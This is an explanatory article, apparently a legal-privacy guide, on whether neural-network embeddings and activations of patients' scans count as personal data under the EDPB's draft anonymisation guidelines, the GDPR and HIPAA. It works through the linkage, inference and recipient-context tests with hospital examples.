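- **Nobody would bother.** The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and may change. The value of the information still matters, because it may justify the cost of an attack.
- **Attacks need expertise.** A recipient can hire someone. The EDPB also considers most known techniques increasingly accessible and feasible on ordinary hardware, and expects AI agents to lower the cost further.
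- **The law forbids it.** Publishers can generally assume that people obey the law, but not if there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. Weak enforcement or similar breaches in the past could provide such evidence.
- **Users signed a contract.** A contract isn't a legal prohibition in this sense. It can support technical safeguards, but it can't replace them.

Restrictions on access matter more, because good security may leave outsiders with no reasonably likely way to get the data. The publisher must still consider what authorised users could do and whether the data might leak.

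A recent dispute over Google's search data is a poor precedent for a hospital that chooses to publish embeddings, though some data holders may cite it as an example of a more lenient approach to contracts. The case arose under a separate law that requires Google to share search data with competitors. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the EDPB accepted an approach to anonymisation backed by contracts, although it called the click data highly unique. In the letter itself, EDPB chair Talus (2026) describes the EDPB's comments as "highly contextual" and warns that the measures may not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances.

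### Three criteria applied to activations

Data that meets all three criteria in the draft guidelines counts as anonymous. If it fails one, the publisher has to investigate further, because a failure doesn't prove that anyone is identifiable. The definition of linkage below follows *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The last column, which concerns unprotected embeddings of patients' scans, is an interpretation, not the EDPB's view.

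| Criterion | What it requires | Likely result for the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values is unique to one person | Fails |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a person's data to data about them elsewhere with high confidence | Often fails if another scan exists |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data | Often fails if the embeddings show disease |

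An embedding with 4,096 unrounded numbers is almost certainly unique, so it isolates a single record. Rounding hardly changes this, because even keeping only whether each number is positive or negative leaves 2^4,096 possible combinations. But a unique vector can identify someone only if it can be connected to a person.

The EDPB suggests that data about a physical state may pass the linkage test if the state changes over time and many patients have similar values. A single pulse reading could be an example. Anatomy changes much more slowly, so brain-scan embeddings can be used to match people across sessions a year or more apart.

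A conclusion about a person doesn't count as inference if it comes only from knowledge about people in general. One can test this by removing the person's data, repeating the analysis and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. For example, a classifier trained on the embeddings might show that a certain pattern usually means pneumonia. Removing one patient will hardly change this finding. But if someone finds Anna's embedding and uses it to conclude that she had pneumonia in March, that conclusion depends on her data.

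The same distinction applies to reconstructed pictures. A patient's scar counts as leaked information if it appears only when the attacker uses that patient's row, but features that an image generator would add to any face don't.

Membership can also count as an inference, so a record from an HIV clinic could fail this criterion if someone can find a known person's row in it.

If an attack can identify even one person with enough confidence, the publisher must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, unless they handle that person's data separately. A success rate of 0.02% could therefore be too high. However, the EDPB gives an example of an attack it doesn't count as successful, in which the attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of many guesses is right. For embeddings, a publisher should therefore check whether the similarity scores show which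 matches are reliable.

### Different recipients, different answers

Publishers can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, they ignore differences between recipients and check whether anyone who had the data and any other information needed could identify a person. This is cautious, and may lead them to treat anonymous data as personal. Under the contextual approach, they examine what each recipient could realistically do. This follows the legal standard more closely, but a publisher may overlook something a recipient has. The EDPB suggests that publishers can start with the simplified approach and use the contextual one if they find a possible attack.

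For most unprotected embeddings of private scans, the simplified approach would probably find such an attack. The answer under the contextual approach could vary. Suppose that a European hospital sends the same file to three organisations:

- A university receives it for independent research. The university has no other scans of these patients and can't realistically get any. If inversion doesn't reveal anything identifying and the security is good, the file may be anonymous for the university.
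- A nearby clinic also receives it for its own research. The clinic has treated some of the same patients and has their named scans. If the encoder is available and linkage works, the file is probably personal data for the clinic.
- A cloud company processes it on the hospital's instructions. The EDPB assesses such data from the hospital's perspective, so the file is personal data for the company even if its staff couldn't identify anyone.

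In split inference, a cloud company that runs the later layers of a network for a hospital may receive only activations. If it acts on the hospital's behalf, it still can't avoid the GDPR by arguing that activations aren't pictures.

The university should also consider leaks. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute with strong security still counts hackers and accidental recipients among the people who might obtain its table of patient data. The institute's case for anonymity depends on these people not knowing which patients are in the table. A file of embeddings may not offer that protection, because a very close match to a known patient's scan could show that the patient is in the file.

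For an open download, the publisher has to consider practically everyone, including journalists, data brokers and the clinic that has the patients' other scans. If any of them can link a record to a patient, the record is unlikely to be anonymous.

Activations from ImageNet photographs could be personal data, even though releasing them reveals almost nothing that isn't already public. A photograph of a recognisable person is not anonymous even when it is public, and anyone may be able to recover it from its early-layer activations. The research group would therefore need to consider the GDPR even if its privacy risk assessment was correct.

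### Whether the rules will change

The guidelines are not final. The EDPB accepted comments on version 1.0 until 30 October 2026, and it doesn't appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The court judgments the guidelines draw on already apply, but details such as the wording of the three criteria could change.

EU lawmakers are also considering amendments to the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus. The original proposal would have changed the definition of personal data to include parts of the EDPS v SRB ruling. The EDPB opposed this, according to Stephenson Harwood's summary. The member states' governments agreed on their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but still have to negotiate the final text with the European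 Parliament.

A record can stop counting as anonymous even if the law doesn't change. The EDPB recommends that holders of anonymised data reassess it periodically, because attacks improve and new data becomes available for matching. For example, a hospital might release vectors from a private encoder and publish the encoder's weights with a paper two years later. Anyone who had kept the vectors could then run a white-box search.

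### Health privacy rules in the United States

*Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, because it determines whether privacy rules apply. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, gives healthcare providers and insurers two ways to de-identify patient data.

Under the Safe Harbor method, hospitals remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, full-face photographs and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. They must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. Removing names and dates from an embedding file may not be enough. If someone can use the vectors to recognise patients by their anatomy, the vectors work much like fingerprints, and it is unclear whether they count as biometric identifiers. A hospital that ran a successful linkage test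 would also struggle to claim it didn't know of the risk.

The other method is Expert Determination, in which a qualified expert must conclude that the risk of identification is very small. The expert considers what an anticipated recipient could do with the data and other reasonably available information. This method is closer to the European test, and linkage and inversion experiments would be useful evidence for it. The EDPB's list of possible attackers is broader because it can include hackers and other unintended recipients. The difference is smaller for an open download, because the publisher should anticipate that anyone might receive the data.
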